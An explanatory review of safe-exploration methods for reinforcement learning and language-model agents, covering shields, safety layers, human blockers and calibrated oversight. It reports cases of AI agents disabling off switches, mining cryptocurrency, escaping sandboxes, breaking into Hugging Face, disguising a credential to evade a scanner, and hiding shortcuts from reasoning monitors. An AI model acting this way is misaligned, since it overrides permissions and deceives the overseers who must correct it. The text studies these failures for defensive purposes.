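| "Mop the outlet" earned a penalty | The robot learns to propose something else |
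| "Mop the tile" earned 1 | The robot learns about the tile, but not directly about the outlet |
| Both of the last two | The robot learns about both from one step |

Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved training. But in one of the grid worlds in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), penalised agents learned a worse route. The only agent to find the best route received no penalty and could offer the shield three actions in order of preference. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe, so the shield has to stay on after training.

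The record can also affect whether an agent learns to avoid supervision. Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, using a small grid world where a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Agents trained by Q-learning, a standard algorithm, left the switch alone, while agents trained by two other methods disabled it.

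Q-learning estimates the value of an action as

reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state).

Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will be free to take the best action next. If the training data records only the actions carried out, overrides never lower this estimate, and the agent gains nothing by preventing them. One version of another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the next action actually carried out. It gives lower values to states where the supervisor intervenes, so the agent avoids them.

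In a second test, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit. The supervisor first ran the policy in a simulation and blocked it in reality if it exploited the flaw in the simulation. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both settings and was caught every time. Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward, produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning agent, although it earned less reward, because its behaviour exposes the flaw.

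An agent that ignores overrides may also ignore disruptions it should avoid. In another grid world, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made the agent's later moves partly random. The Q-learning agent drank it because it ignored this randomness. It would have taken the randomness into account if the record had contained its intended moves rather than the executed ones. A designer can therefore record executed actions for overrides that the agent should not resist, and intended actions for damage that it should avoid. The proofs cover agents that store every value in a table, so agents with neural networks may behave differently.

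Penalizing the agent for blocked proposals complicates this choice, because the agent can avoid the penalty by finding a harmful action that the filter lets through.

### Shields built from a formal rule

Before training, Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this is always true" or "this is true in the next step".

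In one example, an agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, trying to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed.

The computation treats the problem as a game against the environment:

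1. Start with all the states that satisfy the rule.
2. Remove every state from which the environment could force a violation, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield then allows an action only if every outcome in the model leads to one of the remaining states. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it could close the valve, and the tank would be full. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

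The shield leaves everything else to the learner, including how to save energy. The shield needs to model only what the rule covers. In the video game Seaquest, the agent learned from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had rescued. With the shield, the agent never broke the rules and scored about as well as it did without one. In a driving simulation, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

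Building a model of the environment is the main obstacle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates it automatically for small grid worlds. One has slippery ground beside lava, so the agent can fall in by chance. The software calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava, and the designer sets a threshold for acceptable risk. In another grid world, the shield assumes that an opponent will do its best to catch the agent, so the agent doesn't have to learn to escape by trial and error.

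### Making the smallest correction

A robot arm or cooling system has a continuous range of actions, so a filter cannot list the safe ones. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer that moves the proposed action just far enough to meet the limit. It predicts the next value of a cost, such as a temperature, as

c + g·a

where c is the current value, a is the action, and g gives the effect of each part of the action. A small neural network estimates g for each state. The correction is then

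λ = max(0, (c + g·a − limit) / (g·g))

corrected action = a − λg.

Suppose the predicted cost is 0.5 + a₁, the limit is 1.0, and the policy proposes (0.8, 0.3). The predicted cost of this action is 1.3, which is 0.3 over the limit. Here g = (1, 0), so λ = 0.3 and the corrected action is (0.5, 0.3). The second number stays the same because it doesn't affect the predicted cost. If the predicted cost were 0.5 + a₁ + a₂, both numbers would fall by 0.3, giving (0.5, 0).

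The formula assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. Suppose a second cost, 0.5 + a₂, has the same limit, and the policy proposes (0.8, 0.9). The layer makes only the larger correction, giving (0.8, 0.5), which still breaks the first limit. Dalal and colleagues suggest combining such limits, for example by using the distance to the nearer of two walls.

The researchers tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or spaceship had to stay inside a region. With the layer, the ball or spaceship never left the region in ten training runs per task. Penalizing the agent for approaching the edge never prevented every exit, whatever margin the researchers chose. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

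The count of zero violations excludes any that occurred during the earlier data collection. The researchers trained the cost model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and each episode ended when time ran out or the object crossed the edge. A real system would need a cautious controller to step in before the object crossed the edge.

The layer also predicts only one step ahead. A fast spaceship can't stop in one step, so the layer had to start correcting the agent's actions some distance from the wall. A small margin like this works when actions have short-lived effects, but it would not help if an action caused harm much later.

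### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the system's approach to danger. The designer chooses a function b that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then requires

b(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × b(current state)

where η (eta) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres behind the one in front, so b is the gap minus 2. With a gap of 12 metres, b is 10. If η is 0.2, b must be at least 8 after the next step, so the car may close the gap by at most 2 metres. In the step after that, it may close it by only another 1.6. With η = 1, it could go straight to the limit in one step.

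*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines this rule with a Gaussian process that learns how the real system differs from a rough model. The filter makes the smallest correction to the action that satisfies the rule even if the model is off by its full margin of error. If no action satisfies the rule, perhaps because the motor is too weak, the filter picks the one that comes closest to satisfying it.

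In Cheng and colleagues' simulation, the pendulum stayed within its safe angles throughout training, although the initial model's values for its mass and length were off by 40%. In simulated traffic, the car with the filter always kept its distance, while almost every trial without the filter included a collision. They also update the policy around the corrected actions instead of the ones it originally proposed. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter no longer had to intervene.

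The method needs a safe set that the system really can stay inside. Finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

### Correcting only movement towards danger

A filter can also make it hard to leave a dangerous area. ATACOM, a safety layer for robots, allows free movement along the boundary of a constraint but reduces movement at right angles to it. Near a wall, this prevents a collision but also weakens movements away from the wall.

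Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by having the layer ignore a constraint when the proposed action would not bring the robot closer to the boundary. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, robots with this change learned faster, and some also performed better in the end.

Violations were usually no higher than with the original layer, except early in training, but they were not zero. In the air hockey task with a full robot arm, faster movements may have caused small violations because the safety layer's model omitted the motors' forces and the low-level controller. Magliano and colleagues say that the change preserves ATACOM's safety guarantee, but the guarantee assumes a perfect model.

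### A person as the filter

All these filters need someone to define danger in a form that a program can check. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, let a person decide instead. They tested the method on three Atari games:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. The agent took a safe action instead and received a penalty.
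2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little.
3. The person withdrew. The game returned to normal speed, and the Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

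| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped other agents from entering the forbidden area, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for doing so.

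Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment repeated part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker failed to detect the danger, probably because this position looked so different from its training examples, and the death rate rose until it was almost as high as without oversight.

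The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20 but still left about 100 deaths per million frames.

Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes, but whose actions were not blocked, never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, it attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes, and the attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both learning and random action selection. An agent therefore needs the Blocker for as long as it keeps learning.

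### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, this took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per forbidden attempt × 120 examples). The total was low because the untrained agent tried the forbidden action often. Once it had learned to avoid the action, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching, so examples take longer to collect as the agent becomes safer.

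In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

Safe exploration needs scalable oversight here, partly because human attention is scarce. The paper suggests calling a person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar or dangerous region, or blocking a doubtful action until someone has time to judge it. The program that decides when to call must not miss any new kind of danger.

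Human intervention also depends on the overseer's judgement. The researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that a person could spot and prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To block that mistake, the overseer would have to understand its consequences better than the agent does. A trained critic might help by explaining the danger, but it would have to do so before the agent acts. A missed danger here leads directly to harm, not just to a wrong reward as when an overseer misses a flaw in a finished answer.

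Robotics researchers have since found ways to learn more from each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several, including ThriftyDAgger and RLIF. ThriftyDAgger requests help in new or risky situations. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction does not have to be nearly perfect. *UniIntervene++* itself trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over if that agent fails.

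### Judging imagined behaviour

A person can also judge dangerous behaviour before any agent carries it out. In 2019, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues proposed ReQueST, which first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour. The model generates imagined episodes, people label them as good or bad, and a reward model learns from the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only after this training. The method generates episodes that the reward model rates very high or very low, or is uncertain about, so people can correct the reward model's mistakes early.

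With ReQueST, people don't have to wait for rare catastrophes or react in time to stop them. In 2022, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues tested it in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples near a cliff edge. Contractors supplied both the recordings of safe behavior and the labels. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Some risk remains, including from dangers that the learned model can't simulate correctly because nobody recorded anything like them.

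More recent work also tests policies on imagined episodes, but often without human labels. Vignola and colleagues, for example, use a cost function that the designer defined in advance. Their method deals with uncertainty about what will happen, rather than uncertainty about what people would consider harmful, as ReQueST does.

### How filters fail

A filter with a wrong model can let a dangerous action through. In the safety-layer example, suppose the cost rises by 1.2 per unit of a₁ instead of 1. The corrected action then produces a cost of 1.1, above the limit of 1.0. An outcome outside the predicted range is a sign that the model is wrong, even if the outcome does no harm. In Alshiekh's shields, the guarantee ends as soon as the environment does something the model ruled out, so an engineer should switch to a backup policy the first time this happens.

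Average prediction error is a poor test of the model. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Engineers should therefore test the complete filter, especially on proposed actions close to the limit.

If a safety rule is incomplete, an agent can cause harm without triggering the filter. The water-tank shield, for example, controls the level but would not prevent scalding water. People cannot find such gaps by reviewing only blocked actions, so they also need to inspect a sample of permitted actions and compare the filter's log with independent reports of damage.

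A learner may also come to rely on the filter, so that the number of corrections stays high throughout training. An engineer can measure this reliance by switching the filter off in a simulator. A falling number of corrections is reassuring only if actual harm falls too, because the agent may have found harmful actions that the filter misses, as it did in Road Runner.

Finally, harm can build up over many permitted actions, just as small risks added up when a robot kept crossing the weak floorboard. A filter that allows a cleaning robot 10 millilitres of bleach per tile will let it use 3 litres on 300 tiles, which could be dangerous in a closed room. The filter can prevent this only if it keeps a running total and blocks any action that would push the total over a set limit.

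## Applying the methods to language-model agents

A language-model agent uses tools to carry out a request. It writes a command or code, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning on large sets of practice tasks, often in software development, where a program can test the result.

### What changes when actions are text and code

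An agent that writes code has a practically unlimited choice of actions, so nobody can list the safe ones. Similar actions can also have very different effects. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a few characters from one that deletes the whole disk. This undermines the smoothness assumption that SafeOpt and its successors use to infer the safety of untried actions from the results of tried ones.

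Cost functions for agents are hard to define in advance. Safe RLHF limits the harm in a model's answers, but the harm an agent does depends on what its commands do to other systems. The tasks in *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workplaces, were meant to provoke five categories of unsafe behaviour. In 7,224 runs by six models, the researchers found eight recurring patterns, only four of which matched those categories. The others included attempts to get around the restrictions on the agent's environment. A cost function based on the original categories would have missed those attempts.

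Episodes are also long. If a filter wrongly passes one action in 10,000, it has about an 18% chance of letting at least one bad action through in an episode of 2,000 actions.

A coding agent's exploration can affect real systems because the agent runs on a real computer with network connections, whereas a simulated robot is confined to its simulator. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that imitation is often the main form of training where good records of human or agent work exist, partly because it avoids unsafe exploration. Developers who want agents to do better than those records still use trial and error.

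### Unwanted actions during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its coding agent ROME, describes one such case. The company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning in different training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

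The agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer and had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of a task or helped to complete one. The report calls these actions side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning, but it does not explain why the agent turned to mining in particular. If the reward depends only on whether the finished code passes its tests, unrelated actions that leave the code intact do not lower the reward.

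OpenAI's technical report describes a larger case from May and June 2026, when the company was training several research models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Many tasks did not allow internet access or contact between agents, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. One agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to get online through the shared service and failed. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes there and added their own, and within two weeks some had reached the internet.

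An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not learn how significant it was. In late June, an alert led staff to agents misusing the service during a test of hacking skills, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In July, agents in the same kind of test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents only after another security alert on 19 July.

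The break-in happened during testing, but the model mainly responsible had trained while the notes and the internet access were available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later review of the model's written reasoning during one training run. Training had reinforced attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools, and these attempts had become more common as the training went on. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident, though it cannot show how much.

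Impossible tasks contributed too. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. A trainer can reduce this pressure by checking that tasks have solutions and by rewarding an agent that correctly reports when a task has none.

### Isolation, permissions, approval and review

Developers mostly respond to such incidents with ordinary security engineering. They have documented this work in more detail than any use of debate or amplification on their products. Each security measure resembles a method from reinforcement learning and has a similar weakness.

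| Measure | Similar method | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Training in a simulator | A shared service connects it to the outside |
| Limited permissions | Masking, which removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices | Agents share or find credentials |
| Blocking destructive commands | A shield | The rule does not recognise a harmful command |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Human intervention | People get too many requests, or each step looks harmless |
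| Monitoring the whole session | A filter that keeps a running total | The monitor misreads the agent's purpose |
| Review of training runs | Hidden checks for reward hacking | The agent's written reasoning leaves out what it is doing |

The OpenAI case shows why the first two measures depend on each other. The sandboxes were separate, but many used the same credentials for the software service, so one agent's discovery could help the rest. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research workloads in July and has since announced stricter isolation.

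ROME's software can check a command before and after it runs, and can warn about or intercept destructive ones. Alibaba's team also wants agents to do nothing irreversible without explicit permission. This rule is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety as the ability to return. An agent can undo an edit to a file if a copy exists, but it cannot take back an email or unpublish a secret. Approval is therefore most useful for the few actions that cannot be undone. If agents take a million actions a day and ask about one in a thousand, people must judge 1,000 requests, which takes nearly 17 hours at a minute each.

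Approving actions one at a time also fails when the harm comes from the sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the credential into disguised pieces and reassembled it later, so the scanner did not detect it. In another case, a user told the model to post a result only to an internal channel. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish the result on a public website.

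OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught many more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated the missed actions as low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. A severity rating based on the outcome can therefore understate the seriousness of what the agent tried to do.

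Reviewing training runs is slower, but it can reveal a pattern of unsafe behaviour before training ends. Alibaba's team searched its logs for such behaviour, sorted what it found into categories, and built tasks with similar traps. In one, the agent could finish its work faster by altering protected system files. The team then added examples of safe solutions to ROME's later training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning so that it can step in sooner.

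### When a penalty teaches concealment

Once a monitor can find violations, a trainer may want to subtract reward for each one. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that this can teach an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles, because the penalty applies only to violations the monitor detects.

Suppose an agent completes a task 20% of the time within the rules and 70% of the time by breaking them. Success adds 1 to its reward, and getting caught subtracts 2. If the monitor catches a share q of violations, breaking the rules earns 0.7 − 2q on average, which is more than the 0.2 for following them whenever q is below 25%. With a monitor that catches 40%, the agent at first earns more by following the rules. But if it happens to find a method of breaking them that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, it will earn 0.5 on average,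 and training will reinforce that method.

A cost budget does not solve this problem, because the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty according to the measured cost. When violations become harder to detect, the measured cost falls, and so does the penalty.

Baum also doubts that separate safety training is enough. An agent that can tell safety exercises from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only in the exercises. Alibaba added examples with planted traps, which may have this weakness unless the traps look like ordinary work.

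Google accidentally found a measured example of concealment. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

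| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the second row means that 100 shortcuts became 126, the number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the three rows measure different things. A trainer who looked only at the first row would have concluded that the penalty was working.

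In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though the evidence comes from only two runs. Google uses the example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Trainers can still read the reasoning to find and repair faulty tasks and leaky sandboxes. They also need to check the solutions themselves, because a model that admits to fewer shortcuts may still be taking just as many.

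### Penalising side effects

Few papers apply constrained or safe exploration to tool-using models during training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes close, with a method that limits how often an agent does harm after training. The method builds on attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2020 for agents whose reward may be wrong.

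AUP discourages an agent from changing what it could achieve later. The designer supplies several auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still earn under that goal after taking action a in state s. AUP compares this with a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing:

penalty = sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

It divides the penalty by the sum of the baseline values Qᵢ(s, a₀), multiplies the result by a fixed weight λ, and subtracts the product from the reward.

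Suppose the cleaning robot has two auxiliary goals, sorting books and delivering post. If it does nothing, it could later earn 10 for the first and 6 for the second. If it knocks over a bookcase to mop behind it, it could earn only 4 and 1. The penalty is 6 + 5 = 11, or 0.69 after dividing by the do-nothing total of 16. Mopping around the bookcase changes neither value, so its penalty is zero. The method therefore discourages knocking over the bookcase without the designer having to specify that bookcases matter.

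AUP also penalises increases in what an agent can achieve. It would penalise a robot for taking the keys to every room, because the robot could then pursue many goals more effectively. It would similarly penalise a software agent for gaining administrator access.

The method is hard to use outside small problems because it requires calculating the best achievable reward for every auxiliary goal. It also provides no way to choose λ for a particular level of safety.

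### Calibrating the penalty

Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, each of which simply gives an action a score. An overseer can be a small language model, a hand-written rule or an estimate of uncertainty. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), works as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. The list always includes a safe baseline action, such as handing the decision to a person.
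2. Every overseer scores every action.
3. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's scores.
4. The system carries out the action with the highest usefulness − λ × penalty.
5. It observes the loss, which is 0 if no harm occurred and at most 1, and changes λ to λ + η(loss − α).

Here α is the acceptable average loss and η is a step size. Suppose a thorough piece of code has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 1.5, while the baseline has a usefulness of 0.25. The system chooses the thorough code when λ is below 0.43.

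The last step comes from conformal decision theory, which adjusts a decision rule based on its observed errors without assuming anything about how situations arise. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action, so the rate of harmful actions settles at one in 20. The Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty in much the same way, but uses it to train a policy, while CCO uses its penalty to choose among a fixed agent's proposals.

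### What the guarantee covers

Let λ* be a weight so high that the system always chooses the baseline. After n actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The proof is short. Above λ*, the system takes only safe actions, so λ falls. A single step can raise λ by at most η, so it never exceeds λ* + η. But λ also equals λ₀ + η × (total loss − nα), so the total loss can exceed nα by only a fixed amount, however long the agent runs.

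With λ* = 3, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.3 and a target of 5%, the average loss is at most 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. These limits hold even if someone deliberately chooses the hardest situations.

The guarantee needs a baseline that never does harm, and at least one overseer must score every other action differently from the baseline. Safety doesn't require good overseers, because λ will rise until the system stops making mistakes, but their quality determines how much useful work the system can do. If the overseers score harmful actions almost the same as the baseline, λ has to become so large that the system rejects nearly all other actions too.

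The system must also observe each loss. A delay of D steps adds at most D/n to the bound, and the effect of random errors that average to zero shrinks over time. Errors from concealed harm do not average out, so if a monitor misses half of all violations, the system can report a violation rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. The problem Baum describes therefore affects this method too.

### Two experiments with weaker overseers

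Overman and Bayati first tested CCO on 300 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each bug, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a quick fix, which served as the baseline, as well as a medium and a thorough one. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten overseers, copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each fix and four random files from the project. They did not know what kinds of flaw to expect.

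| Rule for choosing a repair | Repairs with a planted flaw | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed near or below the target. In another test, the researchers raised the share of sabotaged repairs from 20% to 80% partway through. CCO stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold far exceeded it.

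The gain in useful work was small. At a target of 5%, CCO solved about seven more faults than the quick repairs and accepted 15 repairs with planted flaws. A rule that ignored the overseers and picked the thorough repair at random 9% of the time would have accepted about as many flaws and solved 13.5% of the faults, about two faults fewer than CCO. The medium repair was also always safe, but the main comparison does not include a rule that always picks it. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that CCO can keep to a chosen rate than that weak overseers can recognise subtle sabotage.

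The second test used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can lie, steal or betray others to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed moves, and five Haiku overseers each judged one aspect of them, such as honesty or fairness. In one game, with ten runs of 100 moves each, the unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5.

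These games had no neutral move, so the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 count the violations in each option, in separate calls, and used the option with the fewest as the baseline. The same counts determined the loss. A system with these counts could simply choose the most rewarding of the options with the fewest violations, and so commit no avoidable violations. CCO is more useful where harm becomes visible only after the action, as long as somebody then detects it.

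In principle, the guarantee could also cover an agent that is still learning, because it does not require the agent's behaviour to stay the same, but Overman and Bayati tested only fixed models. A target of 1% would still permit about 100 harmful actions in every 10,000. Because no loss can exceed 1, deleting a company's only database would also count no more than any other complete failure. They therefore recommend monitoring individual actions separately for rare disasters.
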